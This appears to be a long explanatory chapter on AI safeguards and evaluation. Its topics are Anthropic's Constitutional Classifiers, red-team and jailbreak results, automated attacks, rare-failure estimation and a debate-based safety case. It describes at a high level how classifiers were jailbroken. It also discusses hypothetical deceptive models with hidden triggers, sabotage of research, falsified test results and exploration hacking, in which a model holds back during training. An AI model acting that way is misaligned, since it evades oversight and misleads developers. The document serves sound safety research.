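Redwood paid people to label its examples. For Constitutional Classifiers, the label mostly comes from the category the model was told to write about, so developers can cover a new danger by editing the list of categories and generating new data.

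One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

### The prototype and the practical version

Anthropic tested two versions that differed greatly in strictness. It invited people to red-team the prototype, or try to break it under test conditions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

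About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through text that the classifier had flagged. A guarantee for the classifier alone would not have covered that error.

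The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Redwood's generator could write another sentence when one was rejected, but a customer has no such substitute for a refused question.

The practical version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude without the filter and 4.4% with it. The filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38 percentage points), an increase that was not statistically significant. Wrong refusals rose more on chemistry questions. When the team applied the same methods to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the filter wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

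The 4.4% is an average over a fixed collection of attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. But no method in the collection got the model to answer all ten questions, which was the result the team cared about most.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones resisted attacks better, as did those trained on more data. The finding about size supports Redwood's suspicion that its classifier was too small.

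### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight until the last two days, when four participants did. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

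The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses. But participants had only seven days, and a determined attacker could keep trying for longer.

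By May 2025 the classifiers were protecting a commercial model, Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic moved its ongoing bug bounty programme to them. Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested several versions before release.

### Why the successor costs less

The original filter judged the request and the answer separately, so it could miss harm that is apparent only from reading the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer in the context of the request. The new filter used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

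The team then reduced the compute needed by running the larger classifier on only a few exchanges. Suppose that classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In an intermediate design, a smaller classifier using a third of a unit checked every exchange and sent about 10% of them to the larger one. The average was therefore 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units per exchange. In the final design, a check that uses almost no compute sends on 5.5% of exchanges, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

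The check that adds almost no computation is a probe, like the ones researchers use to detect whether a model recognises a test. Claude already computes its activations to write an answer, so the probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add up the results. On an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

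Training the probe was less simple, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words and only one of them turn harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position t in the text the weight

w[t] = exp(z[t]) / Σ exp(z[s]), summed over all positions s

where z[t] is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and a positive score indicates harm. If an exchange had only two positions, a harmless opening with a score of −3 and a harmful ending with a score of 3, the opening would have a weight of about 0.25% and the ending 99.75%. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a high weight, as it should, because a single alarm stops the answer.

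When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the exchange classifier's, weighted at 45%. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### How strong the evidence of improvement is

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

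| Design | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

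The final design clearly uses less compute than the original, but it is less clear that it is more robust. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the original, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it had the same rate as the two classifiers in sequence, they would find one or none about half the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

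A footnote in the paper gives a better reason for caution. Red-teamers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. Red-teamers also found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing the final design, but that result may likewise depend on who did the testing.

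Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The earlier figure was a small, statistically uncertain increase in refusals, measured on a different sample. Cunningham and colleagues found that the original design refused 0.073% of ordinary traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third.

### Later attacks and independent tests

In February 2026, UK AISI reported what it believed to be the first successful automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers. Once a program can search for attacks, hours of human effort are no longer a reliable measure of how hard an attack is to find.

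UK AISI has jailbroken every leading system it has tested, but *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time its experts needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Developers seem to have achieved this by working specifically on protection, since a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The protection was also uneven, with jailbreaks taking about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

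FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Testers found them in some systems for about $58 and $278, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail. FAR.AI used a sample of common attacks and presents its standard as a minimum that does not guarantee security.

Real use can reveal failures that paid testing misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a further layer in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. Since June 2026, this has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, though it did not necessarily involve weapons. On Fable 5, the method flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as high priority, with a 1% false-positive rate. That 94% excludes any misuse that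 both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, which is tolerable for selecting conversations for human review but not for refusing requests.

### A narrower target than "never fails"

Anthropic doesn't claim that its filters never fail. The target that Sharma and colleagues chose can be written as keeping this quantity low:

max over strategies s that cost at most B: the share of dangerous questions for which s produces a detailed answer

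B is the limit on an attacker's resources. The target takes the worst case over strategies but averages over questions, so a strategy that gets one forbidden answer and no others barely affects it.

The main argument for this target is that making a weapon takes many steps. An amateur cannot check whether the instructions are right, and so needs reliable and detailed help with nearly every step. Sharma and colleagues set the chance of success at each step to 60%, the share of questions that their best red-teamer answered in full. If partial answers are useless and the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Hubinger's formula for harm that requires several failures works the same way. A universal jailbreak is so dangerous because it removes this independence by giving whoever finds it the answers to all the steps at once.

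Attackers can also get around the assumption of independence by pooling their results. In the prototype test, four reports answered even the hardest of the ten questions at half detail, so the participants together had answered all ten. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggested, because the best reports had mostly exploited the automatic grader. The software developer Simon Willison objected to the target itself, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would already show worrying gaps. His objection is strongest when the attacker is an expert who lacks only one piece of information.

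Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with additional classifiers to block help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to monitor use so that it could quickly shut down any that succeeded. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. In June 2026, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model because of a reported narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone.

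Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave no special advantage, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it was right to compare the model with others, since a jailbreak matters only to the extent that it adds to what attackers can already do.

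Anthropic has since drafted a scale that grades jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can find them. Reviewers can raise the grade if a single output is dangerous enough. This partly answers Willison, because breadth is no longer the only criterion.

Like Redwood, Anthropic sets strict thresholds and deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the thresholds on Fable 5 were at first so strict that the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model.

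Making an attack harder protects people only if attackers can't or won't do the extra work. Requiring seven hours of expert work would stop a casual user but not a state or a well-funded criminal group. One person can also do the work and share the result with everybody else, unless the developer notices and fixes the weakness first. Attackers can also switch to another system, so making one model hard to jailbreak does little good if an equally capable one can be broken for $58.

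The narrower target is therefore reasonable when harm takes many steps, the likely attackers are amateurs and the developer can respond to early failures. Under this target, a single leaked answer is considered low-stakes and a complete set of answers high-stakes. The target is much harder to justify when one answer is enough to cause the harm.

### When the model chooses the occasion

Red-teaming hours measure how long it takes an outsider to find an input that causes a failure. They are weak evidence about a deceptively aligned model, because red-teamers may be unable to produce the input that triggers its misbehavior. For example, the model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have computed. For this reason, UK AISI evaluates the alignment of Claude models as well as testing their safeguards.

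The filters also screen for listed kinds of content, so they might miss a model that sabotaged software or falsified a test result without writing anything about weapons. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could extend the constitution to misaligned behaviour, and a separate classifier would block a forbidden output whatever the model's reason for producing it. But developers would first have to describe the behaviour, and the classifier would have to recognise it in work that may look ordinary.

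Some of the newer defences depend on the guarded model. The probe reads Claude's activations, and self-assessment uses Claude's own judgement. This helps against an outside attacker because the model has already processed the whole conversation. If the model were the attacker, self-assessment would rely on it to report its own misconduct. The probe would not depend on the model's honesty, but Anthropic trained it to detect dangerous requests and answers, not an intention to deceive.

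## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

When red-teamers find no failures, the true failure rate could be zero or one in a billion. Some researchers try to estimate this rate before any test has produced a failure. Such an estimate is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it allows some chance of failure and applies only to a stated distribution of inputs. But it can cover failures too rare to affect a test-set average.

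### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) imagined a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. With random testing, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car was worth releasing. The team wanted to concentrate the tests on situations likely to cause failure, but an agent that almost never fails provides few examples of such situations.

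Their solution was to learn from the agent's earlier versions, which fail much more often. Using records already produced during the agent's training, they trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. They then used the network to estimate the finished agent's chance of failure. These estimates can be far off and still be useful, as long as they rank the starting conditions correctly by risk.

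The team tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell. The guided search generated many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the expected number of trials needed to find one failure, as a median over five agents.

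| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the median humanoid agent, random testing would need over 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent had used in training. It would take 77 hours on average to find the first fall. Guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused falls during training took about 10,000 trials to find a fall in the median case. For one agent it found none, because an agent can learn to handle the cases it practised on and still fail on others.

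### Importance sampling

A search that deliberately favours bad situations does not show how common failures are. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the ordinary distribution p, then reduces the weight of each failure to compensate:

failure rate = E[ c(x) × p(x) / q(x) ], with x drawn from q

Here c(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not.

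Suppose one input in 10,000 belongs to an unusual class, and the system fails on 1% of that class and nowhere else. The true failure rate is one in a million, which 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss. Now suppose the tester draws half of the 10,000 inputs from the unusual class. About 50 of those 5,000 inputs cause failures. The tester has made these inputs 5,000 times as common as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 50/5,000, or 0.01 failures in 10,000 tests, which gives the correct rate of one in a million.

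The method is right on average for any q that can produce every failing input, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the system also fails on every input in a second class, which is unknown to the tester and makes up one input in 100,000. The true rate is then 11 in a million. The 5,000 ordinary inputs in the sample have about a 5% chance of including one from the second class, so about 95% of the time the estimate stays near one in a million. In most of the remaining cases, the sample includes one failure from that class, and its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million.

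Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to choose q. They proved that random error is smallest when q is proportional to each starting condition's ordinary probability times the square root of its true chance of failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, their method needed 750 trials for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the reductions for finding one failure, because a good estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

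The team took the accuracy of the estimates as evidence that the predictor had not overlooked a major kind of failure. They could check that accuracy because they had measured the true rates with millions of simulated runs. A developer who cannot do that many runs would have to trust the predictor.

The estimates also helped in choosing between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank the 36 against each other. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version more than three times as robust as the one random testing would be expected to select.

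Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that this approach assumes the finished agent will fail in ways similar to its earlier versions. A model that became deceptive late in training would break this assumption, because the earlier records would contain no examples of its deliberate misbehaviour.

### Two ways to estimate a rare output

In 2024 two researchers at ARC stated the general problem formally. Given a model M, an input distribution D and a yes-or-no test C of the model's output, the task is to estimate

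P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D

when this probability is too small for random sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple case, using language models with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. They built eight kinds of random input, including strings of English words and fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently.

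The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, so random sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first treated each position in the input separately and sampled tokens more often if they tended to push the model towards the target. The second moved from one whole input to another by changing one token at a time, which let it find combinations of tokens that work together. Its way of choosing changes came from an automated jailbreaking method.

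The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which does not require finding an input that produces the target. The simpler one measured how far the target's score fell below the highest score on each ordinary sample, fitted a bell curve to these gaps, and estimated how often the gap would close. The more complex one split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent.

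For example, suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high. In 100 samples, each part is high once, but in different samples, so no sample produces the target. If the parts are independent, the researchers can combine any first part with any second part. One of the 10,000 combinations produces the target, so the estimate is one in 10,000. With 65,000 samples there are over four billion combinations, enough to detect probabilities near one in a billion. The estimate will be wrong if the two parts are high together more often or less often than they would be by chance, which can happen even when they are uncorrelated.

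Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by recombining activations. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Among the importance-sampling methods, the one that treated positions separately did better on smaller models and the one that changed whole inputs did better on larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

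Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate and a lower score is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalises underestimating a risk more heavily than overestimating it. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer estimating the probability of a failure nobody has seen would have no known probabilities with which to fit such a formula. The task was also unrealistic, as they acknowledged, because a simple filter could block a single dangerous token, while a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

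### Training a model to lower the estimate

Although importance sampling performed better, Wu and Hilton were more interested in activation extrapolation because it might be useful in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with a model's parameters, developers can use gradient descent to reduce it. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. If nobody can find such an input, the estimate is zero and training cannot reduce it. Extrapolation might still give a positive estimate, and training could then make the failure less likely even if nobody had ever triggered it.

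Their example was a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen string, but we can estimate the probability that a random input will produce it as about one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. The trigger in Christiano's RSA-2048 example is similarly easy to check for and hard to produce. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that latent adversarial training also avoids the search for a failing input.

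A low estimate is useful only if it is accurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example of how an estimate can go wrong. Suppose a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time may discard information about how the first answer was computed, treat the two answers as separate coin flips, and estimate a 50% chance of a match. Gradient descent might exploit errors like this and lower the estimate more than the risk, a weakness similar to that of Hubinger's overseer.

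### Estimates that use no samples

The same 2024 post describes how a better method might work. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. Sampling could not measure a probability that low, but someone who understood the network's structure could calculate it.

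In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a working method for a very simple kind of network. Each network had random weights and received random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution. The method starts with a mathematical summary of the inputs, including their averages, their correlations and measures of how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network.

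The advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. The team estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold and compared their method with random sampling that used about the same computation (5,695 samples). Sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. The new method was still accurate to within 30% at probabilities 100 times below that level, around two in a million, and it beat every alternative the team tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below that level.

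They also used this kind of estimate to train one small network to imitate another. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent, probably in part because the method is reliable only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Depth is also a problem. The most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. They don't yet know how to handle input distributions that developers know only through examples, as with almost all text.

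In *returning to arc*, the organisation's executive director calls its wider programme of explaining neural networks mechanistically "an ambitious bet". One critic thinks that good estimates of very low probabilities may be impossible, but that much simpler tools inspired by the idea could still improve adversarial training against rare or deliberately hidden triggers.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive search through the activations of trained language models, which measures the risk of a rare event but does not reduce it. Methods of this kind generally break the event into stages. If there are six stages and one in ten of the samples that reach each stage gets past it, the event has a probability of one in a million, but researchers can estimate the pass rate at each stage from a modest number of samples.

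### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed a method for commercial models that doesn't require a theory of their internals. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. They called the probability that a given query gets a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A model can refuse two queries in a test even though one is a thousand times as likely as the other to get a harmful answer.

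The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the distribution they come from. Jones and colleagues assumed the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution, and made a forecast in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
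2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note what share of queries scored at least as high as each one.
4. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of that share.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

If we write p as 10 to the power −z, a smaller z means a higher probability. The straight line implies that z shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The next table uses invented numbers in which that factor is 1.5.

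| Number of queries | z for the worst query | Elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no harmful answer, but the forecast is that among 100,000 queries, one will produce a harmful answer in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

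### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000.

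The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the worst query in a random set depends on luck. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

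The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's full answers contained key information about a dangerous topic. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, the team forecast how likely Claude was to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions, but these answers may not reflect what a model would do in a real task.

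Besides the danger from the worst query, many small risks can add up to a high chance of at least one harmful answer. Forecasts of this combined risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

These tests covered up to about a thousandfold increase in scale. A service that handles a billion queries a day would require a millionfold extrapolation from a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would take millions or billions of queries.

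Measuring p for full answers also takes a lot of computation, since it means asking the same question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation with importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe model and weights them by how likely the original model would be to give them. This helps with queries that produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. Their method starts many answers and periodically shifts computation to the partial answers that seem most likely to turn harmful.

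*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training agents so that their failures are easier to forecast. During training, the method randomly divides tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. The paper warns that ordinary safety training may not improve forecasts. If such training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail stays the same, and a forecast that was too low may remain so.

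### When deployment differs from the sample

All these estimates apply to inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model. Their tests therefore show how well the method works for larger numbers of queries from that distribution, but not for different kinds of queries.

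An accurate estimate can still be useful after a limited shift in inputs. If no input becomes more than k times as likely in deployment as it was when the rate was estimated, the failure rate cannot rise by more than a factor of k. If the estimated rate is one in a billion and k is 1,000, the rate in deployment is at most one in a million. This is a good reason to reduce failure rates far below what ordinary use seems to require. The bound gives little protection against an attacker who can keep supplying a known failing input.

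ARC's answer is to estimate the failure rate over a distribution so broad that it gives some probability to anything the model might encounter. Developers could add noise to the training data, or treat everything a red team might try as a distribution and estimate the chance that one of those attempts would succeed. But the failure rates that matter then become extremely small. If the broad distribution includes pairs of random 309-digit numbers, the chance that a given pair contains the factors of RSA-2048 is roughly one in 10⁶¹⁷, and the estimate would have to be precise enough to distinguish that from zero. A low estimate would amount to a worst-case guarantee only if someone could prove that the failure rate was lower than the probability of the least likely input, but ARC's methods produce best guesses rather than proofs.

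A broad distribution also contains many strange inputs on which a harmless model might behave oddly. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident. The Alignment Research Center would build a detector for catastrophes from a weaker, trusted model with more time to check each action. It admits that a deceptive model might find harmful actions that the detector could never recognise.

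ARC hopes that even a rough estimate could distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. A deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, even if only once in a trillion times, whereas a harmless model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by chance.

This fails if the model makes no such mistakes. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no input in the estimated distribution would make the model detect 2032, its failure rate there is zero, and even a perfect estimate would be falsely reassuring. Forecasts from the worst queries have the same problem even when the distribution stays fixed, because a small test may not contain the trigger. The ten highest scores would then all come from unrelated failures, and the line fitted to them would provide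 no information about the trigger.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that broader distributions would not catch every deceptive model, such as one that waits for someone to solve a cryptographic puzzle. ARC hopes to build whatever the model knows about its future inputs into the estimate, so that the model could not anticipate an opportunity that the estimate left out. Developers would have to extract knowledge that the model may never reveal in its answers, which ARC treats as a separate unsolved problem.

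## Lowering the stakes instead of guaranteeing the model

Nobody can yet prove that a large model will never fail, and an estimate of its failure rate may leave out the situation that matters. Developers can instead try to use the model only where a few failures would do little harm. This is Christiano's low-stakes setting, where retraining can correct mistakes as they appear. Safety then depends partly on the environment, including what the model can access and how quickly people can notice and stop a mistake.

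The most detailed argument of this kind is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant will not sabotage an AI company's research, even if it could. They called it a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet, and they did not think current techniques could make the argument convincing.

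### The research assistant and the debate

The assistant would work on technical questions about AI research that would each take a person about 5 to 15 days. The developers would run two copies. One would discuss research ideas with staff but could not run code, and the developers would log and monitor those conversations. The other would work in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff would send it a question and let it use the datacentre's computers freely for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It would return something like a research paper, and staff would then reset the datacentre.

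People might not be able to judge such a paper, since the assistant could know more than they do. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose training the assistant through debate. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that dishonest arguments will lose because a capable opponent can show the judge their flaws.

The debate saves work by following only one line of argument. Suppose each claim rests on ten smaller claims, and the argument goes six levels deep. A judge who checked everything would face a million claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the two sides choose one disputed claim at each level, so the judge considers only one at the bottom. If both sides argue well, the result should usually match what a full check would find, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence of which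 player is better.

An older version of debate had a serious weakness called obfuscated arguments. A debater could win with a flawed argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in a practical amount of time. The sketch uses a newer version, prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. Its designers hope this makes obfuscation a losing strategy. It works only on questions where small changes in those probabilities would not change the final answer. On other questions it gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

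### The four claims and the error bound

The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the assistant to debate so well that neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. An assistant that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the assistant is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
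4. With an error rate of at most ε, the assistant cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim depends heavily on the human judges. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but training would reward the assistant for exploiting any mistake that judges make consistently. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. In most experiments so far, debate has helped judges reach correct answers, but the experiments have mostly used one set of questions and have rarely gone many levels deep.

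The error bound changes what retraining can achieve. Christiano's bound on the total loss, ρk√T, assumed a perfect training objective (ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions). For an imperfect objective, Buhl and colleagues suggest

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because retraining cannot remove mistakes that the judges never see. The table uses invented values: ρ = 1, k = 10, ε′ = 0.1%, one unit of value at stake in each decision, and a missing constant of 1.

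| Number of decisions | Loss while awaiting retraining | Loss from errors the judges miss | Total as a share of the value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.11% |

The share levels off near 0.1% instead of falling to zero. As with the original bound, this is reassuring only if no single error matters too much.

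### Exploration guarantees

The first claim could fail if the assistant deliberately held back during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning it. Training cannot reinforce a strategy the assistant never tries, so the debate could settle into a pattern that looks honest even though both sides could do better.

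The safety case therefore needs exploration guarantees, evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues prefer this to searching for scheming directly, because "scheming" is hard to define and developers could estimate forgone reward. One idea is to freeze the side that makes the argument and keep training its opponent. If the frozen side's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. Developers could also train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.

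None of these ideas yet provides a reliable guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. A guarantee would also be much less valuable if the judges rewarded the wrong answers, because a model that explored thoroughly would then be better at finding ways to mislead them.

### Why the setting counts as low-stakes

A model that was honest throughout training might still behave differently in use. The developers would therefore hold debates about every answer and action, and regularly retrain the assistant on the results. They would check each finished paper more thoroughly, using a version of the model trained for that purpose, and accept the paper only if it passed every one of several debates.

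Buhl and colleagues give several reasons to consider this a low-stakes setting. The assistant can affect the world only by persuading staff or through what leaves the datacentre. Continued training should remove any kind of misbehaviour that debate catches. Regular resets make a long plan harder to coordinate. The questions are about subjects on which people should have fewer consistent biases. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the assistant is not vastly more capable than people.

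They then treat every remaining error as if a hostile and highly competent agent had chosen it, because they cannot tell which errors the judges would miss. The case works if successful sabotage requires some number of bad actions, Z, that is more than the assistant can manage in one session. If the assistant takes 10,000 actions in a session and one in 1,000 is bad, an average session contains ten bad actions. If those actions are independent, the chance of at least 30 is about one in four million, so sabotage would be very unlikely if Z were 30. If Z were 5, a typical session would contain enough bad actions for sabotage.

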